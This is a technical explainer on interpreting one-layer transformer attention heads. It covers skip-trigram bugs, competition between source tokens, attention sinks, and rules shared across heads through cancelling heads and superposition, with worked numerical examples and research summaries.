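The last step is to distinguish bugs from interference. *Bay* is a strong output of *keep* because of the phrase "keep … at bay". If *keep* also raised an output that made no sense after any destination token, interference would be the more likely cause.

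The counts in the next table are invented, but they show what the comparison might look like:

| Rule | Source and destination occur | Output follows | Rate | Rate without *keep* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep … in → mind | 10,000 | 800 | 8% | 0.2% | Wanted |
| keep … at → bay | 4,000 | 200 | 5% | 0.05% | Wanted |
| keep … in → bay | 10,000 | 2 | 0.02% | 0.02% | Bug |
| keep … at → mind | 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.01% | Bug |

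A count of zero is informative only if the boosted rate would probably have produced at least one occurrence. The six-token head multiplies the odds of *mind* by 17. If that boost were right, *mind* would follow "keep … at" in about 0.17% of cases, or roughly seven times in 4,000, so a count of zero would be good evidence against the rule. In only 100 cases, the expected count would be 0.17, and zero would mean very little. Many candidates with rare tokens will have to stay undecided for this reason.

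### When a wrong boost becomes a wrong prediction

Most bugs on such a list won't change the model's top prediction. The direct path also contributes to the logits, and its contribution depends on the current token, so it can still rank the right word higher. Suppose that without *keep* the model matches the rates in the second-to-last column of the table. After *in*, *mind* is ten times as likely as *bay*, and after *at*, *bay* is five times as likely as *mind*. When *keep* is present, the head adds 2.84 to both logits after either word, so these ratios stay the same. The probability of *bay* after "keep … in" rises from 0.02% to about 0.33%, but that of *mind* rises to 3.3%.

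The order can change only if the OV entries differ. If *keep* has an entry of 4 for *mind* and 1 for *bay*, the gap is 3, and an attention weight of 0.948 reduces it to 2.84 in favour of *mind*. This helps after *in*. After *at*, it multiplies the odds of *mind* over *bay* by 17, which outweighs the five-to-one lead of *bay* and makes *mind* 3.4 times as likely as *bay* after "keep … at".

In general, the wrong output overtakes the right one when

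$$A_b\,(O_{\text{wrong}} - O_{\text{right}}) > \ell_{\text{right}} - \ell_{\text{wrong}}$$

where the logits on the right-hand side are those the model would produce without the contribution of *keep*. The bugs worth testing first are thus those where the wrong output has a larger OV entry than the right one. A large entry for the wrong output isn't enough. Even when the inequality holds, some third token may still be the model's first choice.

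### Six right answers from one head

Wong's toy head shows how far the current token can make up for the missing interaction. In the example, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. Astrid was born in Singapore but lives in Malaysia, so the two rules for *Astrid* are OV-incoherent.

The OV rows of *Astrid* (empty), *Colin* (4 for *Malaysia*) and *born_in* (2 for *Singapore*) are already familiar. The full example adds *Bernard*, with 4 for *Singapore*, and *lives_in*, with 2 for *Malaysia*. With attention split evenly between the person and the relation, the logits are:

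| Prompt | Malaysia | Singapore | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrid born_in | 0 | 1 | Singapore |
| Astrid lives_in | 1 | 0 | Malaysia |
| Bernard born_in | 0 | 3 | Singapore |
| Bernard lives_in | 1 | 2 | Singapore |
| Colin born_in | 2 | 1 | Malaysia |
| Colin lives_in | 3 | 0 | Malaysia |

The higher logit is correct in all six cases. *Astrid* contributes nothing, so the relation determines which logit is higher. The entries for *Bernard* and *Colin* are twice as large as those for the relations, so they determine the result even when the relation favors the other country. The same arrangement would work for *keep*, which could raise *mind* and *bay* equally, so that *in* or *at* determines which is higher.

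This works because nobody in the example has the opposite pattern to Astrid. Suppose we add Dana, who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore. Now *lives_in* must favour *Malaysia* more than *born_in* does to get Astrid right, but less to get Dana right. With attention split evenly, no OV table can satisfy both conditions. Adding a direct path doesn't help, because it too depends only on the relation. Uneven attention would give the head more freedom.

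The margins in the table are also small. Four of the six prompts have a margin of 1, which would give the correct answer a probability of just 73% if *Malaysia* and *Singapore* were the only possible answers.

Wong uses the example to ask which of a head's matrices store the facts. Every entry of the QK table is 1, so it has rank 1 and contains no information about anyone. The OV table, with rank 2, does all the work. For a whole layer, Wong arranges the logits for every subject, relation and object in a three-dimensional table, and proves that its rank is at most

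$$d_{\text{model}} + n_{\text{heads}} \times d_{\text{vo}} \times (\text{number of relations})$$

Here $d_{\text{model}}$ is the size of the embedding vectors and $d_{\text{vo}}$ is the size of a head's values. The rank of a three-dimensional table is the smallest number of patterns that add up to it, where each pattern multiplies one number for the subject, one for the relation and one for the object. The bound does not include the size of the queries and keys.

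A database has a rank too. Wong's full example also includes the currencies of the two countries, which makes eight facts, but the rank is only 5 because Bernard and Colin each have the same answer for both relations. In practice, a layer can often memorise a database of higher rank than the layer itself, because the correct answer only has to get the highest logit.

Wong tested this by randomly pairing small attention-only layers with databases 3,947 times and training each layer on its database. When the highest logit counted as the answer, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank bound of 80. When the correct answer needed a probability of at least 95%, the limit fell to about one to two times the layer's estimated rank. A layer can therefore put the right answer first for many more facts than it can recall with high probability, much like the toy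 head.

The experiments also support the claim about storage. For a fixed number of parameters, layers with larger values and smaller queries and keys were more accurate. But these layers had vectors of at most six entries and learned only lists of facts. Larger queries and keys also helped when the values were very small, which the rank argument doesn't explain. The best division of parameters may well be different for a language model, where much depends on which of many tokens a head attends to.

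### A bug relative to which text?

The search procedure finds bugs by comparing a head's rules with a corpus, so a different corpus can give a different list of bugs. In a forum discussion of the 2021 paper, Olah, a co-author, wrote that the team had needed its own knowledge of the subject to separate correct skip-trigrams from bugs. In an impartial account of the mechanism, both are rules that the model implements. If the corpus were a collection of warehouse instructions such as "keep the pallets in bay 4", then "keep … in → bay" would be a correct rule, even though the weights had not changed.

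Olah acknowledged that leaving out the bugs could make the description of the model simpler, particularly where other heads or the direct path compensate for them, but that description may fail on other kinds of text. Olah's main concern was whether models will be safe in situations unlike their training, so an explanation that holds only for familiar text was less useful. For that purpose, it makes sense to keep the bugs in the description and record which corpus they were bugs for.

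Some wrong combinations never occur in training. Wong points out that tests of factual recall usually include only questions that have an answer, which leaves out prompts like "Malaysia born_in". If *Malaysia* had an empty OV row in the toy head, that prompt would get the answer *Singapore*, the same as Astrid's. Training would never correct this because the prompt never occurs. In a more extreme example, Wong lists five facts with different subjects and relations but the same object. A model can get all five right by always answering with that object.

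Unlike "Malaysia born_in", "keep … in" is a common combination. Each time a word other than *bay* follows it, the extra probability of *bay* slightly increases the loss. Training therefore creates pressure to remove the bug "keep … in → bay", but not the answer to "Malaysia born_in".

### Attention to pairs of tokens

A bug of this kind could also disappear if attention worked differently. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* proposes HyperAttention, in which the current token attends to pairs of tokens instead of single ones. Leaving out some details, the output at position $i$ is

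$$\sum_{j \le k} A_{ijk}\, V_{jk}$$

where $A_{ijk}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to the pair of tokens at positions $j$ and $k$, and $V_{jk}$ is the value of that pair. The paper's illustration is "keep the deadline in". The pair *keep* and *deadline* can favour *mind* without *keep* having to favour it in every other text.

This illustration doesn't quite remove the bug. The value of the pair *keep* and *deadline* still does not depend on the current token, so the pair favours *mind* over *bay* after *at* as well as after *in*, although people also keep deadlines at bay. The same formula allows a better remedy, because one member of the pair can be the current token, which provides the interaction that an ordinary head lacks. The pair *keep* and *in* can then favour *mind*, and the pair *keep* and *at* can favour *bay*.

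The evidence for HyperAttention comes from small language models trained on web text, each with one layer, one head and a window of 256 tokens. With the same number of parameters, perplexity (the number of equally likely tokens that would be as hard to predict) was 62.28 with ordinary attention and 51.26 with HyperAttention. A version with slightly more parameters reached 48.50. These are reductions in loss of about 0.19 and 0.25.

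These gains are large, but they can't be credited to fixing bugs. Attention to pairs has other uses, such as recognising names and phrases made of two tokens. The models also have MLP layers, which can combine information about *keep* and *in*, so the ordinary model already had another way to correct the error.

HyperAttention also takes a lot of computation. At the end of a 2,048-token context, it has to score about 2.1 million pairs of tokens instead of 2,048 single tokens. The paper describes shortcuts that avoid scoring every pair, but the reported perplexities come from models that did not use them.

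### What the bugs cost

Elhage and colleagues thought that boosting the wrong phrases along with the right ones was probably a good trade for the model. The invented counts make it possible to check this for one case. If an output has probability $p$ and actually comes next in a fraction $q$ of cases, adding $g$ to its logit changes the average loss by

$$\ln\!\left(1 + p\,(e^g - 1)\right) - q\,g$$

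The first term is the increase in loss from taking probability from all other tokens, and the second is the decrease from the times the output comes next. For "keep … in → mind", with $p$ = 0.2%, $q$ = 8% and $g$ = 2.84, the loss falls by about 0.196. For "keep … in → bay", with $p$ and $q$ both at 0.02%, it rises by about 0.003. The wanted rule lowers the loss by over 70 times as much as the bug raises it, which explains why training would leave the bug in place.

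It is harder to determine how much these bugs add to a whole model's loss. Elhage and colleagues raised that question in 2021 and left it for later work. Turner, Wu and Batson addressed a closely related question when they estimated how individual table entries affect a tiny model's predictions. But a bug involves more than one entry. The OV entry from *keep* to *bay* is useful after *at* and harmful after *in*, so deleting it removes a wanted rule along with the bug.

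Measuring the effect of the bug alone would require undoing the boost only where it is wrong. At every "keep … in" in a test text, one would subtract the contribution of *keep* from the logit of *bay*, recompute the probabilities and compare the loss. Applying the corrections for every bug on the list at once gives an estimate of the total effect. The estimate may be too low, because the rest of the model was trained with the bugs present. If the direct path has already lowered *bay* after *in* to compensate, removing the boost leaves *bay* too unlikely, and the estimate omits any loss this adjustment adds in texts without *keep*.

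Elhage and colleagues also asked whether such bugs persist in larger models, and expected other effects to hide them partly but not completely. Spreading OV-incoherent rules over several heads is one way to hide them. A 2025 Transformer Circuits Thread update reported significant evidence that real language models spread attention behaviour over heads in this way, so it is risky to infer a bug in a larger model from one head's tables.

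## Allowing for competition between source tokens

Other tokens in the text can stop a rule from having any effect, even when its source and destination are both present. A head's attention weights sum to one, so one source can gain attention only if others lose it. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the attention a source gets depends on every token the head could attend to.

### How one source silences another

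Suppose we add a seventh token, *import*, to the six-token head, with a key of 4 and a value of 0. The query of *in* is 2, so *import* gets a score of 8 from *in*, and its OV row is empty. In "keep the bay in", *keep* had a weight of 0.948 and the head added 2.84 to the logit of *mind*. In "import keep the bay in", the weight of *keep* is

$$\frac{e^4}{e^4 + e^8 + 3} = 0.018$$

and the head adds only 0.05. The same rule makes *mind* 17 times as probable, relative to an unaffected token, in the first text and 1.06 times in the second. A single token with a score of 8 takes as much attention as 2,981 tokens with a score of 0, which is more than the 2021 models can fit in their context.

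*Keep* gets 55 times as much attention as *the* in both texts, but in the second text *import* leaves them very little to share.

This also changes what an OV entry means. Suppose a head adds $h$ to the logit of an output, and then a new source with an OV entry of $O$ enters the text and takes a share $w$ of the attention. The head now adds $(1-w)h + wO$, a change of

$$w\,(O - h)$$

For *import*, $w$ is 0.981, $O$ is 0 and $h$ is 2.84, so it lowers the logit of *mind* by 2.79 even though its OV entry for *mind* is zero. The same token has no effect on *mind* in "the bay in", where the head adds nothing to that logit. A source therefore pulls the head's contribution toward its OV entry rather than adding a fixed amount.

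### Four strings that no set of rules can predict

In February 2023, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research published a counterexample on LessWrong to the claim that a one-layer model is an ensemble of bigrams and skip-trigrams. The data consist of four strings, ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The model sees the first three letters and has to predict whether T or F comes next. This is an exclusive-or problem, because changing the first letter reverses the effect of the second. C leads to T after A but to F after B, and D does the opposite.

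No single earlier letter helps, since T follows half the time whichever letter one looks at. Adding rules together doesn't help either. Let $q$ be everything that the current token Q contributes to the logit of T minus the logit of F, and let $r_A$, $r_B$, $r_C$ and $r_D$ be the contributions of the skip-trigrams with those sources. Four correct predictions require

$$q + r_A + r_C > 0, \qquad q + r_B + r_D > 0$$

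$$q + r_A + r_D < 0, \qquad q + r_B + r_C < 0$$

Adding the first two gives $2q + r_A + r_B + r_C + r_D > 0$, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is negative. So a set of bigrams and skip-trigrams can get at most three of the four strings right, and its average loss cannot be lower than that of a coin toss.

Shlegeris's solution uses two heads, with these scores from Q:

| Source | Score in head 1 | Head 1 raises | Score in head 2 | Head 2 raises |
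|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

If the string starts with B, head 1 gives B all its attention and adds nothing. If it starts with A, head 1 attends to C or D and raises the right answer. Head 2 does the reverse. After "BC", for example, head 1 rests on B while head 2 attends to C and raises F. (The scores are extreme to keep the example clean. Replacing 100,000 with 10 would work almost as well.)

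A list of rules for this model would be useless. Head 1 has the rule "C … Q → T" and head 2 has the rule "C … Q → F". These cancel when added, as do the two rules for D. A and B determine which head is active, but their OV rows are empty, so they produce no rules.

Shlegeris notes that even a single head can do things that skip-trigrams can't, but one head is not enough for this task. With $s_j$ for the score of the token at position $j$, $O_j$ for its OV entry for T minus its entry for F, and $Z$ for the softmax denominator, the logit difference is

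$$q + \sum_j \frac{e^{s_j}}{Z}\, O_j = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_j e^{s_j}\,(O_j + q)$$

Here $q$ is the direct path's contribution. $Z$ is always positive, so the sign depends on a sum with one term per token, and the four inequalities again contradict each other. Competition in a single head can change how strongly the model favours T, but the model needs a second head to get all four strings right.

### Olah's reply

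Olah welcomed the example but described it as competition between skip-trigrams, and compared them to proteins, which tend to bind to certain other proteins. A protein with a higher affinity can block another from binding. A table of affinities still correctly describes what binds to what, but the reader has to remember that blocking happens. Olah had known that skip-trigrams compete for attention, but had not realised that this could produce behaviour like that in the example.

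Olah also thought Shlegeris might have read a stronger claim into the 2021 paper than the team intended. The paper calls the skip-trigram *models* (the heads) independent, not the rules inside a head.

Shlegeris's proof is sound, and Olah's reply does not dispute it. A one-layer model is not a sum of rules, so adding up rules from a list can give the wrong prediction. In the four-string model, the two QK tables, the two OV tables and the softmax still determine every prediction exactly. Information is lost when someone turns the tables into a list of separate rules. Shlegeris also objects that one can't tell why a score has its value without looking at the other scores and the data. This objection is about whether the tables amount to understanding the model.

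### Preference orders in trained heads

The four-string weights were written by hand, whereas Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe, in *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition*, trained a one-layer attention-only model on a task that depends on two source tokens at once. The inputs are sequences of integers from 0 to 11. In the patterned sequences, the last token is 0 and exactly two of the earlier tokens are from 1 to 4. Each of the ten possible unordered pairs, including repeats such as 3 and 3, has its own correct output. The remaining sequences are noise.

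A model with two heads of dimension 5 solved the task with perfect accuracy. Each head learned a strict preference order over the signal tokens. The first attends to 2 if it is present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1. The second has the reverse order: 1, 4, 3, 2. If the text contains two different signal tokens, one head therefore attends to each.

The order also carries information about tokens that the head does not attend to. When the first head attends to 4, there can't be a 2 or a 3 in the text, or one of them would have taken the attention. The OV row for 4 can leave out the pairs 2–4 and 3–4. In idealised form, the heads raise the outputs for these pairs:

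| Attended token | First head | Second head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–1 | 1–1, 1–2, 1–3, 1–4 |
| 2 | 1–2, 2–2, 2–3, 2–4 | 2–2 |
| 3 | 1–3, 3–3, 3–4 | 2–3, 3–3 |
| 4 | 1–4, 4–4 | 2–4, 3–4, 4–4 |

If the text contains 3 and 4, the first head attends to 3 and the second to 4, and the only pair both raise is 3–4. If it contains 3 twice, both heads attend to 3, and the only pair both raise is 3–3. The first head's OV table has no rule from 4 to the pair 3–4 because, as the QK table shows, that head attends to 3 when both tokens are present.

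The task can be solved without preference orders. A reader of the post pointed out that a single head could attend equally to both signal tokens, with each token raising the logit of every pair that contains it and raising its own double slightly more. That solution is an ordinary sum of rules. Greenspan and Wynroe had also found that one head was enough if its dimension was at least 4. One of them later agreed that the simpler solution exists, but said that models with two such heads still tended to learn the reversed orders. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce preference orders even where simple addition would work, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens with real text.

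*Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason to expect such orders. It studies what gradient descent does to a single attention layer. For each possible last token, it draws a graph of the training data with an arrow from the correct next token to every other token in the text. If, after an equals sign, *container* comes next in a text that contains *container* and *card*, and *card* comes next in a text that contains *card* and *list*, the arrows rank *container* above *card* and *card* above *list*. If another text with *container* and *card* continues with *card*, the arrows form a loop and the two tokens tie.

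Li and colleagues prove that training keeps widening the score gaps between ranks, so attention moves toward the highest-ranked tokens in the text and is shared among any that tie. In the example, attention would favor *container* over *list* even if the two never occurred together in training. The proof assumes that the correct next token always appears in the text and that every token has its own independent direction. It therefore fits copying better than rules such as "keep … in → mind". A head that passes 50,000 tokens through 64 numbers also can't store every possible set of orders.

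A preference order can be hard to recognise in averaged attention patterns. In Adhikari's two-head model, the second head attends to the last mention of the repeated name and to the unrepeated name, whether that comes first or second. A simple ranking of names is enough to produce such an average, even though the head appears to work out which name is unrepeated. It can't use the third name to do this, because the scores of the first two don't depend on it. Suppose X always has a score of 3 and Y a score of 0. In "X Y Y", the unrepeated X gets a weight of 0.91. In "Y X X", the unrepeated Y gets only 0.02, and each X gets 0.49. On average, the unrepeated name gets 0.47 and each mention of the repeated one gets 0.27, although the head only ranks X above Y.

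### Other effects of the context

Neel Nanda, another co-author of the 2021 paper, responded to Shlegeris with a quick brainstorm of things that one-layer models probably do besides applying simple skip-trigrams. Each item suggests something to look for in the tables.

One is decay with distance. "Keep … in → mind" is useful only when *keep* is fairly close, so the position terms could lower a source's score as it gets further away. If every source's score fell like this, the nearest words would get most of the attention whenever *keep* was far away. A head can avoid this by attending to the first token of the text instead. Suppose *keep*'s score starts at 4 and falls by 0.5 per position, the first token always scores 2, and other tokens get negligible attention. *Keep* then gets 62% of the attention from three positions away and 5% from ten, and the first token gets the rest.

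A source token's effect also depends on how many times it appears. Suppose only *keep* and the first token have scores high enough to matter. If *keep* scores 10 and the first token 0, one *keep* gets practically all the attention, so a second changes almost nothing. If *keep* scores 0 and the first token 5, one *keep* gets 0.7% and ten together get 6.3%, so the effect grows almost in proportion to the number of copies. The same OV row can therefore act as a check for whether a word is present or as a rough count, depending on the scores.

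Nanda also suggested that some source tokens indicate the context. Words such as *yield* and *return* are common in Python code. If every destination attended to them, and their OV rows raised the logits of all the tokens that are frequent in Python, the head would shift the predicted word frequencies toward code. The total attention to these words can't exceed one, so once a few have appeared, more would make little difference. The OV row for such a word could consist of thousands of small entries, none of them near the top of a ranked list.

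### Sources that switch a head off

Shlegeris gave a hypothetical example of how competition might matter in a real language model. A head attends to nouns in news articles and raises the probability of related nouns. Those predictions would be wrong in a Python file, so there the head attends strongly to Python keywords and writes nothing. The list of its rules would contain only pairs of nouns and would not show that the rules stop applying in code.

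Softmax attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend to something even when its output should be zero. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves a consequence of this for a task in which a single attention layer must output the average of the preceding tokens when a trigger token appears, and zero everywhere else. As the error approaches zero, the layer has to put almost all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. The other tokens can't absorb this attention because their values must carry the content that the layer averages at the trigger. If the layer uses a ReLU instead of the softmax, its weights don't have to sum to one, and it can solve the task without attending to the first token.

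The same behaviour appears in models trained on text-like data. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) trained a one-layer, one-head model with an MLP on sequences of characters. Most characters follow bigram statistics, but after a trigger character (*t*, *e* or a space), the next character copies the one before the trigger. The head attends to that earlier character after a trigger and otherwise to the start-of-text token, whose value vector is close to zero. They also found a head in Llama 2-7B that is active on GitHub code and dormant on Wikipedia articles. This is the reverse of Shlegeris's example and confirms that the type of text can switch a head on or off in a real model.

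Training seems to push the scores and values of these resting places to extremes. In the small model, the loss had nearly reached its minimum after 1,000 steps, but the start token's score kept rising and its value kept shrinking. Guo and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. When the token's value is close to zero, attending to it adds little to the output, so the head can attend to it more, and more attention puts more pressure on the value to shrink. A very high score for such a token may therefore reflect a long training run more than the importance of switching the head off.

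An inactive head may attend to tokens other than the first. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions about a head's inputs and outputs, a head that switches off completely must do so through the first token. But in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) note that a head can also spread its attention over several tokens with near-zero values. Across 14 large models, they could switch off more than 12% of heads on average, chosen separately for each text, while keeping accuracy on a test of general knowledge within one percentage point of the original. Looking only at attention to the first token would have missed over 7% of the inactive heads, and the size of a head's output was a better guide to whether it was inactive.

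### How to read the tables

Competition calls for a different way of reading the QK table. The search for rules went down a column, from a source to the destinations that favour it. To see what can block a rule, go along the row:

1. Sort the row for the destination by score, with the position terms added for a typical distance. The result is that destination's preference order. The order is the same whether or not the row is centred.
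2. Look at the gaps. A gap of 0.5 means that the higher source gets 1.6 times as much attention, so the two mostly share it. A gap of 4 means 55 times as much, and the higher source all but silences the lower one.
3. For each rule, note which higher-ranked sources plausibly occur in the same text. The example above would become "keep … in → mind, unless *import* is present".
4. Look for sources with high scores and near-empty OV rows. These are the candidates for off-switches.

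The last step needs a separate search because the usual rankings miss off-switches. Multiplying the QK entry by the OV entry gives an off-switch a value near zero, and so does the 2021 formula for choosing which source tokens to list. A better method is to centre each source's whole OV row, measure its size, and plot that size against the source's QK entry. The plot should include the start-of-text token, punctuation, line breaks and programming-language keywords.

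An empty row alone doesn't make a token an off-switch. Rare tokens can have empty rows because training hardly changed them, and a source that occurs in every text is better described as a resting place for attention, with which every other source has to compete. It therefore helps to start by comparing a rule's score with the first token's. If *keep* scores 4 and the first token scores 6, a single *keep* can receive at most 12% of the attention, however large the rule's OV entry is.

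Averages over texts can mislead here. Suppose every text is as short as "keep the bay in", except that one in a hundred also contains *import*. The other tokens then contribute 3 to the softmax denominator in most texts and 2,984 in the rest, or about 33 on average. That average gives *keep* an attention weight of 0.62, but the true weight is 0.95 in the 99 texts without *import* and 0.02 in the one with it. The rule should therefore go on the list at nearly full strength, with *import* as an exception.

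## Checking for rules shared between heads

Because the heads' contributions add up, two heads can together implement a skip-trigram that appears in neither head's tables. An off-switch in one head can be half of such a rule. A reader who ranks the rules of one head at a time will miss the shared rule and may list others that the model doesn't follow.

### Two heads that cancel each other

The first examples came from toy models. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer transformers on random sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. The rules were OV-incoherent, like those for *keep*. When there were more such rules than heads, the models spread each rule over at least two heads. They called this attention head superposition, by analogy with earlier toy networks that represented more features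 than they had neurons. They also warned that studying a head in isolation could be misleading.

At that point the team did not know how the heads did it. Two months later, Anthropic published the algorithm for a simpler model with two heads. For example, with the rules "0 … 1 → 4" and "0 … 2 → 5", where the digits are tokens, the predicting head attends from the current token to itself. It raises the logit of 4 after 1 and of 5 after 2, whether or not 0 has occurred. The cancelling head has the opposite OV rows for 1 and 2 and an empty row for 0. It attends to 0 if the text contains one and otherwise to the current token, so the two heads cancel unless 0 is present.

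Suppose the OV entries are +6 and −6. Both heads give the current token a score of 5 and every other token a score of 0, except that 0 scores 12 in the cancelling head. The logits are then:

| Text | Output | Predicting head | Cancelling head | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 3 1 | 4 | 5.92 | −0.01 | 5.91 |
| 0 3 2 | 5 | 5.92 | −0.01 | 5.91 |
| 6 3 1 | 4 | 5.92 | −5.92 | 0 |
| 6 3 2 | 5 | 5.92 | −5.92 | 0 |

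With a vocabulary of 12 tokens, a lead of 5.91 gives the right answer a probability of 97%. In texts without 0, the two heads have the same attention weights and opposite OV rows, so their outputs cancel exactly, however long the text is.

The model predicts 4 after 1 only if 0 came earlier, but neither head shows this rule on its own. The predicting head looks like a small bigram model in which 4 follows 1 and 5 follows 2. The cancelling head seems to suppress 4 after 1 and 5 after 2 unless 0 came earlier. The entry for "0 … 1 → 4" is zero in both OV tables, so the rule would not appear on either head's ranked list.

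The same arrangement would remove the bug from "keep … in bay". The predicting head would make *mind* more likely after *in* and *bay* more likely after *at*, and the cancelling head would undo both increases unless *keep* appeared earlier in the text.

Two heads are enough for many rules if the rules share a source. If a second source has its own set of outputs, the scheme needs a third head. The predicting head then raises the outputs for both sources, and each cancelling head removes the outputs of one source unless that source is present.

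In trained models, Anthropic found that the two heads divided the skip-trigrams between them, rather than one head predicting and the other cancelling. For example, one head might predict after 1 and cancel after 2, while the other did the reverse. Their OV rows would still be opposites, but neither head would have a single role to read from its table.

### Using the direct path instead

The predicting head attends only to the current token, so its output depends only on that token. The same is true of the direct path, so the second head may be unnecessary.

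Let $D_{bc}$ be what the direct path adds to the logit of output $c$ after the current token $b$. Give the one remaining head an OV entry of $-D_{bc}$ from $b$ to $c$ and an empty row for the source. If the source gets attention weight $a$ and the current token gets the rest, the total is

$$D_{bc} - (1-a)\,D_{bc} = a\,D_{bc}$$

When the source is present, $a$ is close to 1 and the prediction remains, but without the source $a$ is 0 and no prediction is left. The strength of the rule now depends on $b$ and $c$ together, which was not possible with the head's own tables alone. This is consistent with the earlier argument about *keep*, because the source itself contributes nothing here and has an effect only by drawing attention away from the current token.

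The direct path could not play this role in the toy models if their "trivial" embeddings and unembeddings gave each token its own coordinate. In that case, $W_U W_E$ is the identity matrix, and the direct path from 1 can raise only the logit of 1. A single head can't do the task without the direct path either. In texts without 0, the output should be uniform, so the rows of 1 and 2 must be flat. When 0 is present, only the row of 0 can affect the prediction, and that row is the same for both destinations.

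A language model learns its embeddings, so it has this option. The option is limited because the direct path also has to represent real bigrams, and a head that passes everything through 64 numbers can cancel only part of the direct path. Still, a rule can be missing from every head's list even when only one head is involved, so a search for cancelling partners should include the direct path.

### Superposition or the wrong unit?

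Once it understood the algorithm, Anthropic was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in a model's vectors. *An OV coherent toy model of attention head superposition* explains that the two heads do separate jobs, and that the result looks more like a high-level feature built from two simpler ones than a feature spread across heads.

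A reader commenting on that post went further and argued that the analysis had counted the wrong thing. Jermyn and colleagues had counted skip-trigrams, found more of them than heads, and concluded that the model must be compressing them to fit. But the skip-trigrams involve only two operations, predicting and cancelling, and the model has a head for each. The reader took this as a warning that a model that doesn't follow the expected division into parts may be using a different exact method rather than an approximate version of the expected one.

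This criticism seems right for the two-head model, though whether the word "superposition" applies depends on what one counts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) reserve "attention head superposition" for layers that implement more computations than the number of heads those computations are spread across. They note that a computation can span several heads without meeting this condition. Either way, someone reading the tables has the same practical problem, because one head's tables show only part of the rule.

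### Giving each rule its own head

If heads share rules because the layer has too few heads, one remedy is to train a substitute layer with more heads and discourage sharing. In *Gated Attention Blocks*, Mathwin and colleagues did this for OV-incoherent rules. Their substitute has twice as many heads as the original layer and learns to reproduce its output.

Each head also has a gate for every pair of positions. The head computes one number from the destination and one from the source, multiplies them, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. It then multiplies the attention weight by the gate. The gated weights no longer have to sum to one, so a head can output nothing without attending to an empty token.

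A penalty discourages several heads from opening their gates on the same pair of positions. If $g_h$ is the gate value of head $h$, the penalty for that pair is

$$\left(\sum_h g_h^{0.6}\right)^{1/0.6}$$

The penalty is 1 for one fully open gate and about 1.6 for two half-open gates, so it is lower when each rule is left to one head. Mathwin and colleagues also fixed the size of the value and output weights, because otherwise training could shrink all the gates and enlarge these weights to compensate.

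The main example is a four-head model trained on five rules with the source 0. Four of the rules each had a head that could carry them alone, while "0 … 4 → 9" depended on all four heads. In the eight-head substitute, every rule had its own head. A head counted as carrying a rule alone only if the right output kept the highest logit whichever other heads were removed, singly or in combination. The method also worked for a two-head model with three rules, a three-head model with four, and models with hand-written weights.

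It is less clear how much of this is due to the gates. Mathwin and colleagues did not thoroughly compare their gated layer with an ordinary layer of eight heads, or with a gated layer without the penalty. They mainly checked that the substitute gives the same outputs as the original model, not that it computes them in the same way, so its tables may not explain the original. The models had no position information or layer normalisation, and the correct rules were known in advance, which made success easy to recognise.

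The method may also miss other kinds of sharing. The penalty applies to heads that attend to the same source, so it doesn't directly affect heads that divide several sources between them, as in the preference orders described earlier. A commenter pointed out another gap, which arises when a source token carries more information than one head can move. If each of three tasks therefore needs two heads, three heads could cover the tasks in overlapping pairs, or six could cover them in separate pairs. The separate pairs would be easier to interpret, but the penalty is the same because two gates are open for each task either way.

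### Five features in two heads

The cancelling heads are exact, but heads can also share work approximately. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) studied this in a toy model that starts from five "attentional features". Each feature has its own attention pattern and its own OV matrix, like a head with a single function. The model must reproduce their combined output with only two heads. It learns a two-by-five table of mixing coefficients and uses the same coefficients to blend the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

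Some algebra shows what happens to the features. Write $m_i$ for the pair of coefficients that feature $i$ gets, $A_i$ for its attention pattern, $W_i$ for its OV matrix and $X$ for the input, with one row per position. The output of the two heads, before a final ReLU, is

$$\sum_{i,j} (m_i \cdot m_j)\, A_i X W_j$$

Only the terms with $i = j$ are wanted. The others combine the attention pattern of one feature with the output of another, which is the same kind of error as *bay* after "keep … in". They would all disappear only if the five pairs of coefficients were at right angles to one another, but a plane can hold at most two such directions. If the five were spaced evenly around a unit circle, each would have a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

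Anthropic plotted the learned coefficients and saw a geometry much like that of the earlier toy networks with too few neurons. The pattern tended to appear only when the OV matrices were sparse (mostly zeros). Based on the formula, this seems to be because sparse matrices and sparse attention make most of the unwanted terms zero for any given input, so sharing causes little interference.

This justifies the word "superposition" better than the OV-incoherent rules do, but the set-up is artificial. The model is given the five attention patterns and can combine them with negative coefficients, whereas a real head has to compute its own pattern through a softmax, which can't produce negative attention weights.

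### Evidence from trained language models

By 2025 researchers were asking whether real models share attention behaviour between heads at all. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues examined an 18-layer transformer with a multitoken transcoder, a tool that uses 100,000 learned features to approximate a layer. Each feature switches on at a source position, and a weighted combination of the heads' attention patterns carries it to the destination, where it contributes to the output. The weights show which heads the feature relies on.

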